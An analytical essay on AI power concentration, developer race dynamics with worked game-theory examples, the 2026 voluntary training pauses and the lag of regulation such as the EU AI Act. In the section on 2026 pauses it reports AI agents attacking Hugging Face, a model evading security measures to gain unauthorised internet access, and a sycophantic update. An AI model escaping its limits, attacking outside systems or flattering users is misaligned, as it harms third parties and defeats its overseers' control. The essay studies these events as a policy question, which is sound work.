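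In the US economy, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output. Wages therefore pay for much of what people buy, and what people buy steers much of what firms produce. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would people's influence over production. Firms that insisted on human decision-makers would lose business to faster and cheaper competitors. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they hire people, but hardly any equivalents when they use AI. Expectations could speed up the change, because fewer people would train for jobs they expected machines to take over, which would give employers even more reason to automate them.

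The argument about states is similar. Suppose a government that cares only about revenue is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on schools. If better-educated workers later pay an extra $1.5 billion in taxes, it will spend the money. If AI does most of the work and schooling brings in only $200 million, it won't, unless voters make it. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, which political scientists call rentier states. Their governments can be less responsive to the public. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it.

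Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a harmful ideology could flourish without healthy human followers if AI systems could spread ideas on their own. Until now, an ideology that destroyed its followers also destroyed the people who spread it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of economic and political power reinforce each other, which makes it harder for people to use politics to protect their wages or money to protect democracy. Companies that profit from replacing workers have more money to influence laws and public opinion, and the resulting laws help them replace more workers. People might end up in *relative disempowerment*, living comfortably but with little say in decisions. Worse, they could face *absolute disempowerment*, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

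Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He points out that if machines do all the work, the income goes to their owners, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between cheap copies could push those wages down, or governments could tax them heavily. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people rather than pass from humans to AI. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI is technically aligned, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

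An example shows how far economic power could shift even if this objection is correct. Suppose a country's income is 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to owners of capital. Everyone earns the same wage, and the richest tenth own 90 percent of the capital. The other nine-tenths then receive 58, made up of 54 in wages and 4 from capital. Now suppose AI does all the work and raises the country's income to 1,000, all of which goes to owners of capital. The same nine-tenths receive 100, so they are richer, but their share of the country's income has fallen from 58 percent to 10 percent. Almost all economic power has moved to the richest tenth, even though no machine has taken any property.

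Income from capital may also be less secure than it looks. A worker whose savings are confiscated can go on earning, but somebody who lives on dividends or state benefits has no wages to fall back on if the state takes them away. People would therefore depend more on the state's goodwill while the state depended less on them. Broad ownership would help, since millions of shareholders would have a common interest in protecting property, but it would have to come before most people lost their bargaining power.

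Davidson also doubts that the people at the top could lose control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most, and aligned AI advisers could warn them if they were heading for disaster. He expects them to be able to coordinate because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly. One could object that formal authority can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has no say in the amount. But English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and James II fled the country. This history gives some support to Davidson's view that rulers would see the danger and resist.

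Ordinary people might resist too. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios show a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition" and include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail bring it down by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing work and influence could therefore lead to strikes, bans or political upheaval long before AI replaced most workers. Jedlička calls such a break a *social singularity*.

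This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it is less clear that people would win the conflict. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments with automated security forces to be able to predict and shut down protests, which would help the authorities most in the later stages. Strikes and refusals to serve work best while employers still need workers and armies still need soldiers.

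Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because a slow problem can be studied as it develops and better AI will help with the response. That makes sense for problems that leave people able to respond, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, gradual disempowerment would slowly take that ability away. A lasting fall in labour's share of income, or in governments' reliance on taxes from wages, would be a useful early warning.

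### Does better alignment raise the risk?

All these scenarios involve AI systems that people trust with important work, so better alignment could make concentration of power more likely. This is the backfire claim. The philosopher Simon Friederich made the most direct case for it in 2023, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine his argument at length. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that would do practically all intellectual work better than people. Friederich argues that a fully aligned AGI "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". Operators with a near-monopoly on such systems could dominate everyone else, and he expects that somebody would eventually use that power to cause a catastrophe. He therefore rejects obedience to operators as the long-term goal. If liberal democracies permit AGI at all, he wants them to develop it over generations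 as a shared social project, with systems that live alongside people instead of following one group's orders.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that such an AGI would be dangerous but deny that alignment must have this result, since a system could in principle be aligned with everyone. They also distinguish *static* alignment, in which a system shares its operator's current goals, from *dynamic* alignment, in which the system's goals change along with the operator's.

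Suppose a system is trained to run a tax office fairly under today's law, and a new minister wants to use it against his opponents. A statically aligned system will carry on as before, while a dynamically aligned one will adopt his new goal. Static alignment therefore makes a long plot harder, but it also hinders honest correction, because a system that resists a corrupt minister may equally resist a reformer who has found a mistake in the rules. Many safety researchers want *corrigibility*, the ability to correct a system after building it, but people who can correct a system can usually also redirect it.

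The effect varies between techniques. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss *representation engineering*, in which researchers directly alter a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. The same method can also make it less honest. Only people with access to the model's internals can use it, which normally means the developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight. Training on feedback requires less access, since some companies let customers train their models further.

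Robustness research is more promising in this respect. It makes a system's behaviour more stable without giving the system new goals, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct path from this research to misuse. However, a robust system with badly chosen goals would be harder to fix.

Some technical research would also make coups harder. Interpretability tools might reveal a secret loyalty, and control research could require a second person's approval for dangerous orders. The backfire claim is therefore plausible for techniques that make a system obey whoever controls it, but much weaker for research that exposes hidden behaviour or limits what any one operator can do.

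How much alignment research helps someone plotting a coup is unknown. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make their systems follow instructions, so a plotter might get an obedient system even if no safety researcher had worked on the problem. Less alignment would not reliably deter him either, because he might wrongly believe that an unreliable system was loyal, attempt the coup, and lose control of the system as well. It is therefore hard to conclude that alignment research as a whole should slow down, but there is a case for choosing projects according to who could use the results.

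Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose governance measures as what they call "uniform improvements", which lower both the risk of misuse and the risk of AI escaping human control. They suggest independent assessments before release, clearer liability for harm and less intense races between developers. They find that such measures rarely lower one risk while raising the other, and see this as a reason to give governance more weight relative to narrow technical work. Their argument is strongest when the regulator is trustworthy.

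### Rivals, open models and the state

Competition is the main evidence against the more alarming scenarios. Five developers had computing power of the same order of magnitude at the end of 2025, and free, open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025 to 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

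Averages like these can hide differences on particular tasks, but Cloutier and colleagues also report that recent open models can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If a company tried to keep such abilities to itself, others would soon have them too.

A four-month lag would matter more if progress sped up. If some ability doubles every four months, a rival four months behind has half as much of it. If AI began to automate AI research and the ability doubled every month, the same lag would leave the rival with a sixteenth. The lag might also shrink if followers could automate their research just as quickly. But they might not be able to, because the leader could keep its best research system in-house, where Epoch's index would not include it. The kind of exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe would begin with that system, before any public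 release.

An open-weight model also does not come with the hardware to run it. Activists could download the same model as a government but run only a handful of copies, while the government could run a million. Open models spread knowledge and ability much more evenly than computing power, most of which belongs to a few companies. They make a capability harder to monopolise, but do less to prevent one side from having far more of it.

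Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that publishing a model's parameters lets independent researchers study it and reduces concentration of power, but also gives more people the chance to misuse it. Inspectors can visit five companies, but not everyone who has downloaded a model. Having few developers also makes agreements easier to reach and check, which is part of Davidson's reason for optimism. There is a good case for having few developers if the main danger is a terrorist with a dangerous model, but if it is a head of state or chief executive with a loyal model, having few developers concentrates that dangerous power among fewer people.

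Strong regulation could concentrate power further. Licences and expensive tests add to the fixed costs that already favour large companies. They also give officials influence over what models will do, because a government can make approval depend on political obedience, as China's rules on forbidden topics illustrate. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can also apply pressure as a customer. A single national AI project might end commercial races within the country, but it would concentrate power even more by putting the most capable systems and the armed forces under the same leaders.

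The number of developers may therefore matter less than the number of independent people who can see what they are doing and object. In the earlier example, an illegal order that 20 people know about has an 82 percent chance of staying hidden. Five outside inspectors, each with an independent 30 percent chance of discovering and reporting it, would reduce that to about 14 percent. It would take nearly 180 more insiders, at 1 percent each, to get the same reduction. The inspectors could oversee one developer or several, and they could work for a court, a legislature or a foreign partner. But if the leader who gave the order can dismiss all five, they are not independent, and the chance that it stays hidden goes back towards 82 percent.

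## Competitive pressure: why developers cut safety that they value

Competition can cause harm even when every developer's leaders mean well, because safety is partly an externality. A developer that skips a month of testing gets the whole benefit of launching a month earlier, but if its system then does serious damage, other people suffer most of the harm. It therefore has a reason to test less than society would want, even without rivals. Rivals give it another reason, since a careful developer may lose the market to a hasty one.

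### A race between two developers

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two developers are trying to build the same system, and each can work carefully or fast. If both work at the same speed, each wins half the time, but a fast developer beats a careful one 90 percent of the time. A fast winner's system causes a disaster 20 percent of the time, and a careful winner's does so 2 percent of the time. The winner gets a prize worth 100 if its system does not cause a disaster. If it does, both developers lose 50.

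If both developers are careful, each has a 49 percent chance of winning without a disaster, which is worth 49 on average. Each also has a 2 percent chance of losing 50 in a disaster, which subtracts 1 and leaves 48. If both are fast, the same calculation gives 40 − 10 = 30. If only one is fast, it has a 72 percent chance of winning without a disaster. The chance of a disaster is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 18.2 percent, which subtracts 9.1 from each developer's average. The fast developer averages 62.9 and the careful one 0.7.

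| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival is careful | Your payoff if the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 48 | 0.7 |
| Fast | 62.9 | 30 |

Each developer does better by going fast, whatever the rival does. Both therefore race and get 30 each, although they could have had 48 each if both had been careful. Neither has misjudged the danger, and both would sign an agreement that forced them to be careful. So a chief executive can sincerely ask for a law that slows everyone down and still refuse to slow down alone.

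The table leaves out losses to everyone except the developers. If a disaster also causes the public a loss of 1,000, the race raises the public's expected loss from 20 to 200, but neither developer's payoff includes that loss.

### What research, liability and verification change

If technical research halves the risk of fast work from 20 to 10 percent, the race becomes half as dangerous and each developer gets 40. But a developer that races against a careful rival now gets 76.4 instead of 62.9, so the temptation to race grows. If research cut the risk to 2 percent, the race would be no more dangerous than if both developers were careful, which would solve the problem without any change in the competition.

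Research might instead make careful work faster. Suppose better testing tools reduce a fast developer's chance of beating a careful one from 90 to 60 percent. Racing against a careful rival then yields 41.6, less than the 48 from staying careful, and staying careful against a fast rival yields 32.8, more than the 30 from racing. Both developers now choose care, so quicker safety measures end the race in this game, which halving the danger does not do.

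Another approach is to increase the loss each developer suffers from a disaster. If that loss exceeds about 142, mutual care becomes stable, meaning neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice. But mutual haste also stays stable until the loss reaches about 1,678, because a developer that slows down alone will probably lose to its fast rival and still suffer from the rival's disasters.

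Liability can do better than this because a court can charge only the developer at fault. Suppose a fast winner whose system causes a disaster must pay damages on top of the original 50. If damages are above about 83, neither developer gains by going fast when the other is careful. Above 293, each does better by being careful even if the other goes fast. But 293 is almost three times the prize, and a company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have.

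Verification alone changes nothing in the original game, since a developer that is certain its rival is careful will still race. It matters once mutual care and mutual racing are both stable outcomes. For example, if a disaster lowers each developer's payoff by 200, each gets 45 when both are careful and nothing when both race, but a careful developer whose rival races loses 26.6. Each should be careful only if it is at least 74 percent sure that the other will be. Inspectors whom both trust could give them that confidence.

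Verification also helps when developers compete repeatedly, as they do with each new generation of models. In the original game, a developer that breaks an agreement to be careful gains 14.9 once, but loses 18 in every later round if its rival responds by racing from then on. The agreement can hold if the chance of another round is above about 45 percent. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, this threshold rises to 67 percent. The threat of retaliation fails if developers expect the next model to decide the competition, and many of them think recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, could make that happen.

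### Two models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams of AI developers. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses any safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* measures enmity, and at *e* = 1 a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

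Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *seε*/*μ*. The change also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety falls as enmity *e* and the number of teams *n* rise. It rises with *μ*, because lowering safety improves a team's chance of winning by less when capability matters more.

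Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% | 58% |
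| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% | 54% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows how capable any team is. If capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its precautions until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, so a close race is especially dangerous. Inspectors could avoid adding to this danger by reporting whether a developer follows its safety rules without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough.

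The model also usually favours having fewer teams, whereas fear of concentrated power is a reason to want more of them.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states to deploy a technology. In each period, a state can deploy a powerful version that it barely understands, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster harms both states, and both would rather lose the race than suffer one.

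In this model, safer technology can lead states to take more risks. In one example with low enmity between the states, they can settle on waiting or using the weaker version when the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent. Below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Safety research that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 percent can therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements reduce the overall risk because both states are already deploying their most powerful version.

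The same thing happens in the two-developer game. If fast work carried a 35 percent risk, racing against a careful rival would yield only 42.7, so two developers who both started out careful would stay careful, and the danger would be 2 percent. Research that cut that risk to 20 percent would make racing worthwhile and raise the danger from 2 to 20 percent.

This is the most precise form of the backfire claim, and it depends on rivals holding back because they fear the technology. If they are already racing, safer technology makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. Where it might backfire, they suggest waiting to share results until the results reduce the risk substantially, or making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it.

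The two models give different results for close races. Stafford and colleagues find that a state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, if enmity is high and its inferior technology has a good chance of working. They compare this state to a runner who is slightly behind near the finish and can win only by cutting corners. A runner far behind gives up, and one who is level may not want to risk disqualification. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the race becomes more dangerous as the laggard catches up. In both models, more enmity never makes the race safer.

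*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support for the idea that developers who fall behind are more likely to cut safety. People played a race game in which they could advance safely or unsafely. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The participants had no company, employees or reputation to lose, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to a race than of how often AI developers cut safety.

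States have motives for racing that companies lack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on the US–Soviet space race that emphasises prestige, which a country can gain only by coming first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the common claim that safety checks leave a country vulnerable because military superiority deters attack. Superiority sometimes does deter attack when the weapon works, but in Stafford and colleagues' model, a hasty deployment can also harm the state that wanted protection.

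### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The game predicts that a developer will make its caution depend on its competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, fits this prediction well. The policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

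Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Neither text proves that a company weakened a particular safeguard, and both can be reasonably defended. In the game, a developer that switches to care while its rival stays fast reduces the danger only from 20 to 18.2 percent, and its own payoff falls from 30 to 0.7. Fudan University describes a laboratory's report that makes a similar argument. According to the report, a company that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims, so it proposes a pause only if well-funded laboratories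 in several countries stop together and can check on each other. But if every developer waits for the others, they can all follow their policies without any of them slowing down.

An agreement between companies to pause might also be illegal, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports similar worries inside the companies and quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law permits.

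### The pauses of 2026

Several developers slowed down on their own in 2026, contrary to another of the game's predictions. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison is flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement.

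In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again, after one of them got around security measures and gained unauthorised internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it.

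Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Dario Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that slowing down is a competitive disadvantage.

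These decisions are good evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which competition always leads developers to cut safety. They are easier to explain if a disaster is worse for a developer than the loss of 50 assumed in the game. A company whose agents escape and attack strangers may lose customers, face investigations and have trouble controlling its next model, so some caution is in its own interest. Companies may also find it easier to stop when their main rivals are visibly nervous too.

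The pauses were short and partial, though. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Six weeks is about a third of the four months by which open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in early 2026. Developers have shown that they will accept delays of this length, but nobody has yet seen one give up its competitive position for safety while its rivals kept going.

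The pauses also bring the industry closer to a point where safety research might backfire. If a company is holding back a model because it thinks the model is dangerous, it may resume training after a modest safety improvement, whether or not anyone else finds the remaining risk acceptable.

### Calls to slow down

By August 2026, employees of AI companies had published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for preparations to slow AI development if necessary. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a debate about when slowing down would be prudent and whether to prepare for it. The Hugging Face attack alarmed many participants in the debate.

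Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the letter's phrase in September. He thought AI's growing ability to help build its successors had greatly accelerated progress since the summer, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
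- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This makes sense in the game, because inspection is much less of a burden on a developer than slowing down and might convince its rivals that it is being careful. The other steps need partners. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. But an endorsement requires little of a company, and each one would benefit if its rivals took the advice more seriously than it did.

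Amodei also said that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently as agents, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models, and that one or two more years of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His case for slowing down therefore depends on how much technical safety research could achieve in that time.

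On 30 November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for US legislation. Under the most novel one, as summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and could also block models whose capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gave no figures for these thresholds. Anthropic meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

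OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, answered the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, whereas Amodei's waiting period would limit how fast it advances. They also defend competition because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

Tech Trenches criticizes Anthropic's part in this. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see when training starts. Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already described a delay of more than a month as a risk for investors. After the listing, the company presented the delay as leadership on safety. New versions of Claude went on sale in September and November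 as usual.

Much of this criticism is fair, but the prospectus is also evidence in Anthropic's favour. As Tech Trenches concedes, false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something. Outsiders can't judge how much Anthropic lost by the delay, or whether it would have been ready to train in November anyway.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to answer such questions. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting them in, but writes that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to manipulate them. The game suggests that a rival only half convinced by an evaluator's report may still decide to race.

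Other critics suspect that AI companies support regulation out of self-interest. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece about Amodei's earlier proposals, argues that strict testing requirements would protect established companies from competitors, especially those that publish open-weight models. This is a charge of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules in favour of the industry they are meant to restrain. Rules that slow every company equally do preserve the leader's lead, but they would also solve the race problem, so a company's interest in them is poor evidence about whether they are good.

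### Do customers and courts reward safety?

If being careful gave developers enough of a commercial advantage, they would not need rules to require it. Amodei calls his version of this idea the "Race to the Top". A company that adopts a responsible practice attracts good staff and customers, and its competitors copy the practice to win them back. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that the approach has a drawback, because it works best for a company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

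If customers in the two-developer game pay more for a system from a careful developer, that developer's prize rises above 100. Mutual care becomes stable once the prize reaches 130. If both developers are already racing, the prize for care would have to reach about 399 before either would slow down alone. A moderate customer preference for safety can therefore help keep careful developers careful, but is unlikely to end a race.

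Customers also reward only what they can see. A bank will notice if a chatbot leaks its records or gives wrong answers, so it has good reason to pay for a more reliable one. It has much less reason to pay for a small reduction in the chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people, and it could hardly measure that reduction. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning the press reported its training delay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show whether investors were rewarding caution.

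Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but cautions that candidates may praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about what attracts staff. His larger concern is that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. He believes that even the best current safety practice is inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the race.

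Unlike customer demand, liability can penalize developers for harming people who are not their customers. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety law, but he does not think liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees. A court can usually award damages only after the harm has happened, must work out who was at fault, and cannot collect more than the company has. Developers may therefore take lawsuits over ordinary failures very seriously and still discount the largest possible disaster, because others would bear most of the losses.

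## Why rules arrive late: speed, uncertainty and missing evidence

Courts usually deal with harm after it has happened. Legislators can act beforehand, but a law takes years to write, and the technology may have changed by the time the law takes effect. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the pacing problem, in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, ASU News, 2018).

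### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant argued that technology is speeding up while legislatures are often gridlocked, agencies struggle to revise their rules, and courts move slowly. As a result, some technologies fall under rules written for older ones, and others have no meaningful oversight. Slowing research or speeding up the law could narrow the gap, but Marchant thought history made a slowdown very unlikely for anything of great economic or military value. The AI companies' pauses in 2026 are a partial exception, but they were short and voluntary.

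Even if legislatures acted faster, they would still need to know what to regulate. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects while it is young. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it too much to change it easily. Adam Thierer's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge's summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge's example was the car. Engineers could easily have changed its design in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution that millions of cars would cause.

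*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes this as a tension between knowledge and control. A young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only once people use it on a large scale. Railways, for example, turned America's loosely connected local economies into a national one with trusts and monopolies, according to Braden Allenby's chapter in Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). An observer in the 1830s could hardly have predicted the monopolies, let alone the laws that governments later wrote against them.

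Collingridge's dilemma applies unevenly to AI. A company that runs its own model can change it quickly even when millions of people use it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update soon after users complained. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. It can therefore become too late to control a technology years after it appears, or as soon as a developer publishes a model's weights.

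### The AI Act's seven years

The EU's AI Act shows how long a large law can take. The table combines the Council of the EU's *Timeline* with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | National governments agree their position | 19 |
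| 9 December 2023 | Governments and Parliament reach a provisional deal | 31 |
| 21 May 2024 | Governments give final approval | 37 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the worst practices apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply and enforcement begins | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
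| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products apply | 87 |

The EU set the last two dates in July 2026, when it postponed the original deadlines through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules were originally due to cover stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment, credit scoring or policing, in August 2026, and products such as medical devices and lifts a year later.

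Passing the Act took 37 months. Bringing the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems into force will take another 42, so most of the wait comes after politicians agreed on the law. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blame delays in both the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that were supposed to supervise them. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original date was practically impossible to meet.

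The pace of AI made the standards harder to write. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and address narrow systems. Applying such a standard usually starts with identifying what the system is for, which is easy for a program that reads X-rays but not for a model that people use to write poems, check contracts and repair software.

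The postponement also affects which systems the law will cover. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Companies therefore have a reason to launch by November 2027 and then change as little as possible. Systems for public authorities are not permanently exempt in this way, but under the timetable before the Omnibus they had until August 2030 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A government could run a system like Robodebt for a long time before that deadline.

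Not all of the Act is late, however. The bans and the duties on general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models since August 2026. Not everyone thinks speed is the problem, either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

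### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has the best-known measure of AI's progress on long tasks. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a roughly 200-fold increase in three years, during which the EU finished negotiating the AI Act and began applying it.

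*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time of AI's time horizon since 2024 at 89 days. The British government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated about four months. The EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, which at the four-month rate is enough for four doublings, or a 16-fold increase. Even with a quick law such as Illinois' SB 315 on AI, the time horizon would grow roughly 22-fold in the 18 months between the law's signing and the start of 2028 if the trend holds.

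That figure depends heavily on the doubling time. Over the same 18 months, METR's 89-day doubling time would give a 71-fold increase, while the seven-month doubling time it measured over 2019–2025 would give only a 6-fold increase. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level Claude Mythos Preview had reached by May 2026. Twenty-two times 12 hours is more than six working weeks, and METR has no reliable way to test models on tasks that long.

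Task length is also an imperfect guide to what regulators need to know. A model that succeeds half the time may be useless for some jobs and dangerous in others, since a hacker, unlike a surgeon, can try again after a failure. Still, the comparison shows that a law written around what models can do today will probably apply to models with very different abilities.

### Three problems for regulators

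Speed would matter less if regulators could foresee developments and correct mistakes afterwards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why they often can't.

Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities sometimes improve suddenly, though researchers dispute how sudden these jumps really are. Users also find more abilities after release. Asking a model to reason step by step, or giving it a calculator and a search engine, can make it much more capable without any retraining. A regulator who approves a model based on tests done before release may therefore be approving something weaker than what people will later use.

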